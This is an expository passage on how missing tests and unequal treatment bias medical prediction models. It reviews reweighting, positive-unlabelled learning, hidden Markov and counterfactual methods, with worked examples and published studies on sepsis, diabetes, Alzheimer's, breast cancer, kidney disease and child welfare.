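Sometimes the definition of a disease causes untested patients to be counted as not having it. Chang and Wiens (2024) point out in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* that several definitions of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, depend on a blood culture. Under these definitions, a patient who never had a culture counts as free of sepsis.

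The assumption is reasonable for a disease that almost always becomes severe enough for doctors to find it. It may also do little harm if the model is only used to rank patients and doctors already test the riskiest people most. Chang and Wiens suggest that this is why they found less bias to correct in simulations where the less-tested group also had lower risk.

In simulations where doctors tested the lower-risk group more, counting untested patients as healthy made models much worse at ranking patients by risk. In one such setting, a model trained this way had a median AUC of 0.657, compared with 0.815 for a model trained only on tested patients.

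### Reweighting the patients who had tests

A second approach uses the tested patients to represent the untested. In the example, 100 of the 400 tested people, or 25%, were sick. That rate is too high for the whole group because doctors tested people with symptoms more often. Weighting the tested patients can correct for this if the records show who had symptoms.

| | Everyone | Tested | Positive | Weight | Estimated cases |
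|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom recorded | 250 | 150 | 75 | 250 ÷ 150 = 1.67 | 125 |
| No symptom recorded | 750 | 250 | 25 | 750 ÷ 250 = 3 | 75 |

Each tested patient is weighted to represent several people with the same recorded facts, which gives the correct total of 200. In general, the weight is one divided by the patient's estimated chance of being tested.

This works only if testing depends on nothing but recorded facts, apart from chance. Among people with the same recorded facts, the tested and the untested must be equally likely to be sick:

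P(sick | recorded facts, tested) = P(sick | recorded facts, untested)

Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". It fails if, of two patients with identical records, a doctor tests only the one who looks unwell. The tested patients are then sicker than the untested patients they represent, so the weighted estimate of undiagnosed disease is too high. Unequal access can make the estimate too low. People who manage to get a test may be healthier than untested people with the same records if they also have better housing and jobs that the records don't mention.

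In *New-Onset Diabetes Assessment Using Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Electrocardiography* (2022), Jethani, Puli and colleagues used this approach at NYU Langone Health in New York. They trained a neural network to detect diabetes from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, along with basic details such as age and weight. To train and check the network, they needed patients with both an ECG and an HbA1c blood test. Only 1% of 2,479,891 outpatients had both at the visit the researchers sampled.

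They therefore trained a separate model to estimate each patient's chance of having both tests, using age, diagnoses, medications, earlier results and other recorded facts. They used these estimates to weight the tested patients to resemble all the outpatients. To stop a few unusual patients from dominating the results, they treated any chance below 2% as 2%, which limited each weight to 50.

With these weights, the network had an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.69 for a standard questionnaire from the American Diabetes Association. At thresholds that found about 70% of cases, 13% of the people the network flagged had diabetes, compared with 9% for the questionnaire. Jethani and colleagues also applied the network to 95,629 patients who had had an ECG but no HbA1c test. It flagged 36,355 of them, and the researchers estimated that 5,380 of those flagged had undiagnosed diabetes.

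Nobody tested those 36,355 people, so the estimate of 5,380 depends on the weights. Jethani and colleagues calculated that, in the worst case, the network's advantage over the questionnaire would disappear if the weights were 20% too low for every patient the network misclassified and 25% too high for every patient it classified correctly. They thought such errors implausible, since even dropping the weights altogether changed the comparison much less.

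That is fairly reassuring about the comparison, because the errors would have to line up with the network's mistakes to distort it. But dropping the weights shows only how much the recorded reasons for testing matter, not the unrecorded ones, such as how ill a patient looked. The count of 5,380 is also less reliable than the comparison. If untested patients were half as likely to have diabetes as tested patients with the same records, the count would fall by half.

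Weights also can't represent people whom doctors never test. If a clinic tests only patients above a strict threshold, the data contain no tested patients below it to weight. Chang and Wiens note that estimates become unstable even when some patients have a very small chance of being tested. In their simulations, the model trained only on tested patients had the best median AUC, but its AUC fell to 0.623 in the worst case.

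### Treating undiagnosed patients as unlabelled

Many datasets show who was diagnosed but not who was tested. Positive-unlabelled learning is a family of methods for such data. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey of the field, describes how it applies to medicine, with diagnosed patients as positive examples and everyone else as unlabelled, meaning they may or may not be sick.

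A common assumption, which *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) credits to Elkan and Noto, is that every sick person has the same chance, *c*, of a recorded diagnosis. The recorded cases are then a random sample of all cases, and for a patient with inputs *x*

P(recorded | *x*) = *c* × P(sick | *x*)

If researchers know that *c* is 50%, they can double every predicted risk. If they don't know *c*, they can't work out the true risks from the records alone, because a lower *c* and a higher rate of disease would produce the same records. Many methods assume that some combinations of symptoms occur only in people with the disease, in which case the recorded rate among people with those symptoms would equal *c*. Shanmugam and Pierson consider this assumption unrealistic in medicine, where symptoms rarely make a diagnosis certain.

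The assumption that all cases have an equal chance of being diagnosed is also doubtful. In the example with the 400 tests, doctors found 75 of the 125 cases with a recorded symptom (60%) but only 25 of the 75 without one (33%). The weaker "selected at random" assumption allows the chance of a recorded diagnosis to vary with a patient's characteristics. Researchers then have to estimate how it varies using data that still contain no confirmed healthy patients.

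Shanmugam and Pierson instead gave up on the actual rate and estimated only how much more common a disease is in one group than in another. They assume that

- everyone with a recorded diagnosis has the disease;
- within a group, every sick person has the same chance of a diagnosis, although this chance can differ between groups; and
- people with the same symptoms are equally likely to be sick, whichever group they belong to.

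Under these assumptions, the chance that a patient in group *g* has a diagnosis is

P(recorded | *x*, *g*) = P(sick | *x*) × *c*<sub>*g*</sub>

Suppose 25% of people in each of two groups have a symptom. In the better-served group, doctors have diagnosed the disease in 40% of people with the symptom and 8% of people without it. In the worse-served group, they have diagnosed it in 25% and 5%. The overall recorded rates are 16% and 10%, as in the earlier example. Diagnosis is 1.6 times as common in the better-served group, both among people with the symptom and among people without it. The third assumption rules out a difference in disease between people with the same symptoms, so the method attributes the whole gap to diagnosis and estimates that the disease is equally common in both groups.

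The data are not enough to determine how common the disease is. They fit any rate from 16% in both groups, if doctors have found every case in the better-served group, to 40%, if everyone with the symptom is sick.

The result depends most on the third assumption. The same records would arise if doctors found the same share of cases in both groups but, among people with the same symptoms, the disease were 1.6 times as common in the better-served group. Shanmugam and Pierson offer two checks. At least one assumption is false if a model that lets the link between symptoms and disease differ by group fits the diagnoses better, or if the method predicts the wrong diagnosis rate for one group. The data in this example would pass both checks under either explanation, and Shanmugam and Pierson acknowledge that no check can prove anything about unrecorded disease.

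They also show that under one plausible violation, where the same symptoms imply a higher risk in the group in which the disease is more common, the method gives a lower limit on the difference between the groups. Poor access could cause this kind of violation. If clinicians record fewer symptoms for a worse-served group, people in that group with no recorded symptoms will be sicker than people in the other group with none recorded. The method would then underestimate the worse-served group's share of disease.

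Shanmugam and Pierson tested the method on real hospital visits to which they had added a simulated disease. It accurately estimated the ratio of the disease's prevalence between groups, while some existing methods gave ratios more than four times too high. They then applied the method to women admitted to hospital from a Boston emergency department, and estimated that intimate partner violence was about twice as common among patients recorded as legally unmarried as among other patients. The result agrees with earlier research, but it applies only to women ill or injured enough to be admitted.

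### Undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease in Los Angeles

In *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease*, Tran, Fu and colleagues (2025) used outside estimates of how common Alzheimer's disease is. Among 97,403 older patients at UCLA Health, 4,250 had a diagnosis of the disease. The recorded rates were well below those that long-term studies had found by assessing people directly.

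| Group | Recorded at UCLA | Outside estimate | Share the final model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4.3% | 10% | 18.7% |
| African American | 5.8% | 18.6% | 22.0% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 4.3% | 14% | 18.5% |
| East Asian | 3.9% | 7.4% | 19.3% |

The researchers first trained a model to separate diagnosed patients from everyone else. They labelled undiagnosed patients who scored lower than every diagnosed patient "reliable negatives". Next, they labelled the highest-scoring undiagnosed patients in each racial or ethnic group as positive, aiming to match the outside estimate for that group. They also labelled more low-scoring patients as negative. They trained the final model on all these labels and chose a separate cut-off for each group.

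The final model found 77% to 81% of cases in each group. An ordinary model with the same inputs, trained to treat undiagnosed patients as not having the disease, found 39% to 52%. But patients counted as cases if they had a diagnosis of Alzheimer's, or a related diagnosis or medication that the researchers used as a proxy for it. Four of the model's 20 most important inputs overlapped with those proxy diagnoses. The results therefore show that the model could find patients whose records already contained signs of dementia, but they provide little evidence about how well it would find patients who had never mentioned memory problems to a doctor.

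The shares in the last column of the table are also a problem because the researchers chose the cut-offs to match the number of patients with a diagnosis or a proxy, which was far above the outside estimates for some groups. The model flagged East Asian patients at 2.6 times the outside rate. UCLA's patients may be sicker than the general population, or the proxies may include many people with other forms of dementia. Either way, the outside estimates influenced the training labels but not the final number of people flagged.

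Tran and colleagues also compared genetic risk scores for Alzheimer's, which do not depend on access to a doctor. Patients the model flagged had higher scores overall than those it did not, but among African American patients their scores were slightly lower (3.83 against 3.96). The researchers suggest this is partly because the scores come from studies of people with European ancestry and work less well for others. If so, the study's most independent check was weakest for the group with the highest outside estimate.

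### Filling in missing results by repeated estimation

Chang and Wiens, who helped define disparate censorship, developed a method for data that record who was tested. It is a form of expectation-maximisation, which alternates between guessing the missing data and refitting a model to the guesses. They assume that tests are always correct, that the recorded inputs contain everything that affects both testing and disease, and that a patient's group affects testing but not the risk of disease once the inputs are known.

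The procedure has five steps.

1. Train a disease model on tested patients only. Call its predicted risk *ŷ*.
2. Train a second model on everyone to predict each patient's chance of having a test, *t̂*, from the inputs and the patient's group.
3. Give every patient a provisional label, *Q*. For a tested patient, *Q* is the test result. For an untested patient, it is the disease model's current prediction, such as 0.2.
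4. Retrain the disease model on all patients to minimise *L*(*Q*, *ŷ*) + *Q* × *L*(*ỹ*, *ŷt̂*), where *ỹ* is the recorded label (0 for anyone untested) and *L* is a standard penalty for wrong predictions.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the predictions settle.

The first part of the formula keeps the predictions close to the provisional labels. The second compares the record with the chance that a patient is both sick and tested, *ŷt̂*. For an untested patient, it lowers the predicted risk, and lowers it more if the patient was likely to have been tested. Suppose an untested patient has a provisional risk of 20%. On its own, one update would lower it to about 17% if her chance of being tested was 90%, but only to 19.7% if that chance was 10%. Predictions therefore fall least for the people whom doctors tend not to test, which offsets some of the advantage that frequent testing gives other patients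 in the records.

The method improved fairness more clearly than accuracy. Chang and Wiens simulated two groups, one with half as much disease as the other but twice as likely to be tested. They measured fairness by the area between the two groups' ROC curves, which is zero when a model separates sick from healthy people equally well in both groups at every cut-off.

| Method | Median AUC | Worst AUC | Worst gap between groups |
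|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation-maximisation | 0.787 | 0.768 | 0.060 |
| Tested patients only | 0.815 | 0.623 | 0.083 |

The new method was more dependable, though usually a little less accurate. Every method left large gaps between the groups when doctors tested very few people, but training on tested patients alone was good enough when doctors tested most people.

Chang and Wiens also used hospital records of 5,301 patients to predict sepsis. About 90% of these patients had had a blood culture, so the researchers treated the recorded diagnoses as true. They hid some of the results to imitate doctors who give too much weight to certain symptoms. In the main comparison, their method had a median AUC of 0.620, compared with 0.593 for the next-best method and 0.633 for a model trained on the full results. None of these models predicted sepsis well. Because the researchers simulated the testing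 decisions, the experiment could not show whether the method finds sepsis that real doctors missed.

Both of their measures assess how well the model ranks patients by risk. A model can rank patients well while underestimating everyone's risk, and the second part of the formula lowers the risk estimates for untested patients. The method may therefore help a clinic decide whom to test next, but these experiments do not show that it can estimate how much disease is undiagnosed.

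### Adding known prevalence and limits on doctors' decisions

The methods that use test records so far assume that the records contain every important reason for testing. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, drop that assumption. In their model, each patient has a risk score, *r*, made up of recorded features, *X*, and an unrecorded part, *Z*, such as visible pain:

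*r* = *Xβ* + *Z*

The chance of disease rises with *r*. The chance of a test rises with

*αr* + *Xδ*

Here *α* measures how strongly testing depends on risk, and *δ* represents everything else that affects testing, such as screening policy or discrimination. A negative *δ* for a group means doctors test its members less than they test other people at the same risk.

Without more information, many combinations of these quantities fit the data about equally well. A similar model that the economist James Heckman introduced in the 1970s avoids this problem only by assuming an exact shape for the distribution of the unrecorded part. Balachandar and colleagues instead add two constraints from medical knowledge. The first is the overall rate of the disease in the population, and the second is that some features affect testing only through risk. For example, they might assume that doctors test tall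 people for cancer no more often than short people at the same risk.

They applied the model to breast cancer in 54,746 women aged 45 or under in UK Biobank. Over ten years, 51% had a mammogram, and 3% of those women had a cancer diagnosis. National statistics suggested an overall rate of 2%. Simple arithmetic then gives the rate among women without a mammogram:

(2% − 0.51 × 3%) ÷ 0.49 ≈ 1%

The constraint thus sets the overall rate of cancer among the untested women, and the rest of the model estimates which of them are most likely to have it.

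Without the constraint, the model's estimate of breast cancer risk rose with age and then fell, which contradicts decades of research. Britain invites women for screening from age 50, so younger women who have mammograms tend to have a particular reason and are at higher risk than other women their age. Constraining the model to the known rate kept it from applying their higher risk to all younger women.

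Balachandar and colleagues checked the results in four ways.

- Among women who had had mammograms, 6.0% of those in the highest fifth of predicted risk had cancer, against 1.8% in the lowest fifth. Among untested women who came back for a later visit, the figures for the following period were 4.1% and 1.6%.
- The researchers had withheld family history from the model. Of the women with the highest estimated unrecorded risk, 15.6% had a family history of breast cancer, against 7.5% of those with the lowest.
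- The model identified known risk factors, including genetic risk and earlier biopsies.
- It found extra testing among women aged 40 to 45, many of whom reached screening age during the study.

The result for untested women matters most because their outcomes were missing. However, it covers only women who returned, and they may have had better access to care than those who did not. The predictions were also only modestly accurate, with an AUC of 0.63, similar to that of established breast cancer calculators.

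The estimates of *δ* suggest that doctors tested Black and Asian women less than White women at the same risk, but the sample included too few Black and Asian women to rule out equal testing. There was clearer evidence that genetic risk influenced testing less than it should have, probably because most doctors did not know their patients' genetic risk.

Both constraints can be wrong. If national statistics count only diagnosed cancers, the "known" rate also omits cancers that no doctor finds. UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier than the general population, so the national rate may not apply to them. An overall rate also does not determine the rate in each group. If cancer were underdiagnosed mainly in one small group, the total would barely change.

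### Using the stage at which doctors find a disease

Records often show how advanced a disease was when a doctor found it. If one group's cases are usually advanced at diagnosis, doctors may be finding them late. In *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026) used this information to estimate the equal-testing outcome, meaning who would have a diagnosis if doctors tested everyone as often as they test a chosen reference group.

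They used a hidden Markov model, which describes a condition that changes over time and that observers see only now and then. Each person is in one of three stages: no disease (0), early disease (1) or late disease (2). People can get worse but not better. In each period, the chances of moving between stages are

| From | To no disease | To early | To late |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disease | 1 − *h* | *h* | 0 |
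| Early | 0 | 1 − *β* | *β* |
| Late | 0 | 0 | 1 |

where *h* depends on the person's characteristics and *β* is the same for everyone. A test reveals the stage without error. The chance of a test depends on the stage and, for people with early disease or none, on the group. The model assumes that late disease causes obvious enough signs for doctors to find it equally fast in every group.

For each person, the researchers considered every possible history of stages. They calculated the probability of the person's test record by adding up

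P(history) × P(test record | history)

over all the histories, and chose the values of *h*, *β* and the testing rates that made the actual records most likely. They then replaced each group's testing rate with the reference group's and calculated each person's chance of a diagnosis by the end of the study. People with a diagnosis kept it, and some people without one received one at random according to these chances. Finally, the researchers trained an ordinary prediction model on the completed data.

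In a simulation of 50,000 patients, doctors found early disease half as often in the underserved group, at 5% per period against 10%. Equal testing would have produced 1.34 times as many diagnoses in that group as a standard model predicted. The new method reduced this observed-to-expected ratio to 1.02, where 1 is perfect. Because the patients were simulated, the researchers could compare the predictions with what equal testing would have found.

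The simulation also showed two ways the method can fail. When tests missed 10% of early cases and 5% of late ones, the ratio improved only to 1.20, and the method estimated that 65% of early cases became late in each period, although the true figure was 10%. When the disease progressed faster in the underserved group, the method attributed some of the faster progression to slower diagnosis and overcorrected, giving a ratio of 0.90. The second failure matters for unequal care because poor treatment or living conditions can make a disease progress faster.

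### The kidney disease result

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues then applied the method to chronic kidney disease in 123,460 UK Biobank participants. Doctors diagnosed 3,524 of them within five years, most at a late stage. The method estimated that 58% of people with the disease had been diagnosed by the end. Among people without diabetes, the observed-to-expected ratio was 1.55 for a standard model and 1.01 for the new one.

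The ratio of 1.01 looks like the simulated result but is much weaker evidence. Nobody had tested all the participants, so the researchers had no record of what equal testing would have found. The "observed" diagnoses in the ratio included the ones that the hidden Markov model had filled in. A model trained on those diagnoses should match them closely, and the ratio would have been just as good if they were wrong. The researchers repeated the analysis on resampled data, which guards against fitting chance patterns but not against a false assumption.

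Other research gives the result some support. The method estimated that early kidney disease takes about four years to become late disease, which agrees with published studies, and earlier British research also found that about half of cases were undiagnosed. UK Biobank's blood tests at enrolment could provide a more direct check, although they would miss kidney disease that shows up only in urine.

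The correction also had little to do with unjust access. The reference group was people with diabetes, high blood pressure and heart disease who were White, male and outside the most deprived fifth. (One of the paper's equations implies a reference group without those three conditions, but the results fit the description in the text.) People with diabetes had about ten times the odds of a urine test in any six months, for the good medical reason that diabetes damages the kidneys. The method therefore mostly estimated what would happen if doctors monitored everyone as closely as they monitor people with diabetes.

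Differences between social groups were much smaller, and some were in an unexpected direction. Women had 31% lower odds of being tested than men with similar characteristics. But non-White participants had 49% higher odds than White participants, and people in the most deprived fifth had 11% higher odds than others. The researchers suggest that the last two groups may have had other illnesses that the model did not include. The standard model's ratio was almost identical for men (1.51) and women (1.52). Leaving out sex, ethnicity and deprivation made the predictions for women worse, raising their ratio to 1.66.

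### Bounds instead of a single estimate

Economists and statisticians sometimes make fewer assumptions and accept a range as the answer. In the example with 400 tests, anywhere from none to all of the 600 untested people could be sick. If the tests are accurate, the rate must be between 10% and 70%, but that range is too wide to be of much use.

Suppose 400 of 1,000 people are tested for a disease and 100 test positive. If the test is accurate, the share of all 1,000 who are sick could be anywhere from 10% to 70%, because nobody knows how many of the 600 untested people have the disease. Doctors usually test people who seem more likely to be sick, so the untested are probably no more likely to have the disease than the tested, 25% of whom were positive. On that assumption, at most 150 of the untested are sick, and the overall rate is between 10% and 25%. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by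 Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) applied limits of this kind to the first months of COVID-19, when few people had been tested. Assumptions about whether tested people were more likely to be infected than untested people were enough to rule out the suggestion, made by some at the time, that the infection was about as deadly as flu.

This assumption could be false in a group with worse access to care. If the people with the least access are also the sickest, untested people may be sicker than tested people, and the true disease rate could be above the upper limit.

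Test errors widen the range of possible disease rates. Suppose a clinic tests everyone, 10% are positive, and 2% of healthy people get a false positive. If the test detects 95% of cases, the actual rate is 8.6%, but if it detects 80%, the rate is 10.3%. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) shows that researchers who know only a range for a test's accuracy can find only a range for the disease rate, and it gives the narrowest range the data allow.

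Differences between doctors can make the range narrower. Suppose a clinic assigns patients to two doctors at random. The first tests 80% of her patients and finds disease in 18% of all her patients, so the rate is between 18% and 38%. The second tests 30% and finds disease in 10%, so the rate is between 10% and 80%. Because assignment is random, the two groups have the same rate on average, and only rates from 18% to 38% fit both doctors' results. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops this idea and proves that, under its assumptions, the resulting limits cannot be made narrower. The method helps most when at least one doctor tests nearly everyone, and there may be no such doctor in an area where every clinic is short of staff.

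Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, place a limit on a model's error instead of on the rate of disease. They ask how badly a model trained on one hospital's patients could perform in the wider population. They combine the hospital's records with census-style data on a few characteristics that affect who goes there, such as income and education. For the other characteristics, they use only averages and assume the least favourable case. They also assume that every kind of person in the population has some chance of appearing in the records, and that the recorded outcomes are correct. Developers can therefore use the limit to assess the effect of patients missing from the data, but not the effect of missing diagnoses in the patients who are present.

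Liu and colleagues criticise earlier worst-case methods because the ranges they produce are often too wide to use. That is a fair criticism when a clinic has to decide whom to test, but a wide range is still useful as a warning. If the ranges for two groups overlap, as 10% to 25% and 16% to 30% would, the records are not enough to determine which group has more disease, and any method that gives a definite answer must be relying on an assumption.

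### Testing the assumptions

The most direct way to check any of these methods is to test a random sample of the people doctors did not test. The sample need not be large. If 10% of untested people are sick, testing 500 of them would usually give an estimate within about 2.6 percentage points of the true rate. Researchers would need a sample of this size in each group they want to compare, and would have to make sure that cost, distance and distrust did not keep the worst-served people out of it.

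| Method | Main assumption | Outside data that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Count the untested as healthy | Almost nobody without a test is sick | Tests of a random sample of untested people |
| Reweight tested patients | Testing depends only on recorded facts, and everyone has some chance of a test | Random tests of untested people, compared with tested people who have the same recorded facts |
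| Positive-unlabelled learning | Recorded cases are a random sample of all cases, or differ from the rest only in known ways | Blood tests given regardless of need, as in UK Biobank, to compare recorded and unrecorded cases |
| Relative rates (Shanmugam and Pierson) | The same symptoms mean the same risk in every group, and diagnosis is random within a group | The same kind of tests, comparing people with the same symptoms across groups |
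| Expectation-maximisation (Chang and Wiens) | The inputs contain every shared cause of testing and disease, and group affects only testing | Random tests of untested people in each group |
| Bayesian model (Balachandar and colleagues) | The overall rate is known, and some features affect testing only through risk | A household survey that tests people directly, and a record of doctors' reasons for ordering tests |
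| Hidden Markov model (Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues) | Tests are accurate, and the disease progresses at the same speed in every group | Repeated tests of everyone in a study at fixed intervals |
| Bounds | Depends on the method; for example, that untested people are no sicker than tested people | Random tests of untested people, or a check that different doctors' patients are alike |

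## Estimating health under equal treatment

Testing everyone would complete the record of who is ill, but the recorded outcomes would still reflect unequal care. In the earlier example of a disease that clinicians always detect, they treated 90% of sick people in the better-served group and 60% in the worse-served group. The death rates among all sick people, treated or not, were 12% and 18%. The claim that equal treatment would lower the 18% to 12% depended on the assumption that treatment alone explained why untreated patients died more often. Researchers working with real records have to defend that assumption.

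### Two outcomes for each patient

Statisticians describe the problem with potential outcomes. Let *A* = 1 if a patient gets a treatment and 0 if she doesn't, and let *Y* = 1 if she dies. Each patient has two potential outcomes, *Y*<sup>1</sup> with treatment and *Y*<sup>0</sup> without it, but her record can show only one of them. If clinicians treat a share *p* of the better-served group, a simple version of the equal-treatment death rate in the worse-served group is

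*p* × E[*Y*<sup>1</sup>] + (1 − *p*) × E[*Y*<sup>0</sup>]

Both averages cover every sick person in the worse-served group, but the records give the death rate with treatment only for those who got it, and the death rate without treatment only for those who didn't. Using the recorded rates in place of the averages requires three assumptions, which *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) and *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson, 2023) both set out.

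Consistency means that a patient's recorded outcome is her potential outcome under the treatment she got:

if *A* = *a*, then *Y* = *Y*<sup>*a*</sup>

Estimating health under equal treatment requires a well-defined treatment. Boyer and colleagues warn that health records often group different versions of a treatment under one name, and unequal access makes this worse if disadvantaged patients get the poorer version. *Patient and Hospital Factors Associated With Differences in Mortality Rates* examined Medicare patients hospitalized with COVID-19. Among 10,758 Black patients, 13.48% died in hospital or left for hospice care within 30 days. When the researchers simulated sending them to the same hospitals as White patients, in the same proportions, the figure fell to 12.23%. A dataset that recorded only "admitted to hospital" would miss that difference.

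Consistency also fails if treating one patient changes another's outcome. In an understaffed clinic, an extra appointment for one person may mean a longer wait for someone else.

Exchangeability means that, among patients with the same recorded facts *X*, the treated and the untreated would have fared equally well under the same treatment:

*Y*<sup>*a*</sup> ⊥ *A* | *X*

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". This assumption resembles the "missing at random" assumption about testing. Poor access makes it less plausible, because people who go without treatment may also have arrived later, with more advanced disease, and their records may lack the diagnoses researchers need to adjust for this. Coston and colleagues acknowledge that no one can test the assumption with the same records.

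Positivity means that some patients of every kind receive each treatment:

P(*A* = *a* | *X* = *x*) > 0

If nobody in a remote county gets an operation, the records contain no local outcomes from which to estimate its effect. Researchers then have to use results from patients elsewhere, who may differ in ways that change how well the operation works. They can look for such gaps in the data if they know which characteristics to check.

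### When untreated patients are sicker to begin with

In the worse-served group, 12 of the 120 treated patients died (10%), as did 24 of the 80 untreated patients (30%). In the simplest case, the treated and untreated patients differ only in treatment, and the earlier figure of 12% under equal treatment is correct.

The totals could be the same even if the untreated patients were sicker, perhaps because people who struggled to get treatment had also waited longer to see a doctor.

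| Severity | Treated patients | Deaths among treated | Untreated patients | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 5 (5%) | 40 | 6 (15%) |
| Severe | 20 | 7 (35%) | 40 | 18 (45%) |
| All | 120 | 12 (10%) | 80 | 24 (30%) |

At each level of severity, treatment lowers the death rate by ten percentage points, half the difference in the totals. The other half arises because severe disease was three times as common among untreated patients. If the records include severity, researchers can apply each death rate to everyone with that severity, 140 people with mild disease and 60 with severe disease:

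- everyone treated: (140 × 5% + 60 × 35%) ÷ 200 = 14%
- nobody treated: (140 × 15% + 60 × 45%) ÷ 200 = 24%
- 90% treated: 0.9 × 14% + 0.1 × 24% = 15%

Equal treatment would therefore prevent 6 of the 36 deaths instead of 12. The worse-served group's death rate would still be three percentage points higher than the better-served group's 12%. Earlier care or better living conditions might have narrowed the remaining gap, but equal treatment after diagnosis would not.

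A researcher with only the totals would calculate 12% in both cases and couldn't detect the mistake from the data. The opposite error can also occur. If doctors treat the sickest patients first, the treatment looks less effective than it is, and the researcher will underestimate how many deaths equal treatment could prevent.

### Predicting risk under a chosen treatment

The same reasoning can produce an estimate for each patient. An ordinary prediction model estimates E[*Y* | *X*], the average outcome of past patients with inputs *X* under whatever treatment they received. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* (2020) explains that such models can't properly answer "what if" questions, because developers choose and combine the inputs to predict accurately under existing care.

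As a result, a model can mistake high-risk people for low-risk ones. Suppose that 30% of patients with certain symptoms die without treatment and 10% die with it. A hospital that treats 90% of them will record a death rate of 12%. A doctor who takes 12% as the risk without treatment will underestimate that risk by 18 percentage points. *Doubly Robust Counterfactual Classification* (2023) describes how this could happen when a model is used in a new place. A model trained where most patients get an effective treatment is likely to miss high-risk people where few patients get it.

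Coston and colleagues proposed instead predicting the risk if nobody intervenes, E[*Y*<sup>0</sup> | *X*]. Under the three assumptions, this equals the average outcome among untreated people with the same inputs, so developers can train the model on untreated people alone.

They first tried this on 100,000 simulated people, for whom they knew the outcomes both with and without treatment. Treatment cut everyone's risk by 90%, and 55% of people received it. If no one had been treated, 40% would have had a bad outcome, but only 17% did. The ordinary model looked better than the new one when checked against the recorded outcomes, but the new model was better when checked against what would have happened without treatment.

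Their real data came from child welfare, where the statistical problem is the same. They used more than 30,000 calls to a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, about suspected abuse or neglect. Staff decided whether to investigate each call, and the outcome was whether anyone contacted the hotline about the child again within six months. An investigation could prevent a second call, so a family it had helped looked safe in the records.

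Social workers later placed some of the children outside their homes, which Coston and colleagues took as a sign of very high risk. If staff had investigated the half of calls with the highest scores, the ordinary model would have missed nearly 50% of these children and the new model 27%. This check is useful because it doesn't depend on the models' own label, but it relies on social workers having judged the danger correctly. If they were quicker to remove children from some families than from others, placement would be a distorted label too.

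The exchangeability assumption may also be easier to defend for these calls than for many patients. The county had more than 1,000 pieces of information about each call, including most of what staff used to decide, whereas a hospital may have very little data on someone who rarely sees a doctor.

Past treatment can mislead auditors as well as developers. Return to the first version of the example, and suppose a perfect model flags the 60 sick people in each group who would die without treatment. Treatment saves 36 of them in the better-served group and 24 in the worse-served one. An auditor who counts every flagged survivor as a false alarm will find that the model wrongly flagged 20% of survivors in the better-served group and 15% in the worse-served group, although it made no mistakes. Coston and colleagues therefore calculate error rates from *Y*<sup>0</sup>. (They imagine changing the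 treatment, whereas a different idea, called counterfactual fairness, involves imagining a change to the person's race or sex.)

### Heart risk without statins

Boyer and colleagues tried a similar approach with statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. US guidelines recommend statins for certain patients if their risk of a heart attack or stroke without the drugs is above 7.5%. But the studies that supply the data follow people for years, and many participants start taking statins during that time.

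The researchers used 4,149 participants in a US heart study and trained two models with the same inputs. One was an ordinary model that ignored statin use. For the other, the researchers stopped following participants when they started statins and gave extra weight to similar participants who had not started them. The ordinary model generally underestimated the risk without statins.

The ordinary model nevertheless had a slightly lower average squared error against recorded outcomes, at 0.069 compared with 0.072 for the other model. When Boyer and colleagues estimated each model's error if nobody took statins, the order reversed, with 0.090 for the ordinary model and 0.087 for the other. These differences are small compared with the margins of error. Three ways of estimating performance without statins also gave noticeably different results, which suggested to them that at least one of the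 models behind those estimates was wrong.

The method can produce a model that clinics with sparse records can use. Developers need detailed information to correct for who got treatment, but the finished model doesn't have to use all of it. For example, they could use income and distance from a hospital to calculate the weights, then build a calculator that needs only age and blood pressure.

Predicting untreated risk also avoids what *Prediction meets causal inference* (2020) calls the "prediction paradox". If a high score leads a doctor to treat a patient successfully, an ordinary prediction turns out to be wrong because the doctor acted on it, but a prediction of what would happen without treatment can still be right.

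Untreated risk helps a doctor decide whom to treat, but it is not the equal-treatment outcome. For a patient with inputs *x*, that is a blend of her two risks:

*p*(*x*) × E[*Y*<sup>1</sup> | *x*] + (1 − *p*(*x*)) × E[*Y*<sup>0</sup> | *x*]

Here *p*(*x*) is the share of similar patients in the well-served group whom clinicians treat. For the calculator for births after a caesarean, the "treatment" would be staff decisions during labour. A birth record may show that a woman had a caesarean without showing whether staff would have waited longer for someone else. In that case the developers can't calculate the blend, however many birth records they have.

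### How much of a gap would remain

Health officials may be more interested in how much of the gap between two groups would remain if one factor were equal. Jackson and VanderWeele (2017), in *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities*, developed a method for estimating this. They imagine giving each member of the disadvantaged group a value of the factor drawn at random from the advantaged group, while leaving everything that came before that factor, such as childhood poverty, unchanged.

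Jackson and VanderWeele demonstrated the method on wages. Black men in a long-running US survey earned about a third less per hour than white men in 2006, and earlier research suggested that differences in educational test scores explained most of the gap. But childhood poverty can affect both test scores and wages. Comparing only men with similar levels of childhood poverty accounts for this, but it also removes the part of the racial gap that comes from Black children being poorer. Jackson and VanderWeele wanted to equalise test scores while leaving the difference in childhood poverty in place.

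In the simplest version of their method, the remaining gap is

θ + *r* × (φ − γ)

where

- φ is the original gap;
- γ is the gap between men with similar childhood circumstances;
- θ is the gap between men with similar childhood circumstances and similar test scores; and
- *r* is the share of the effect of childhood circumstances on wages that does not operate through test scores.

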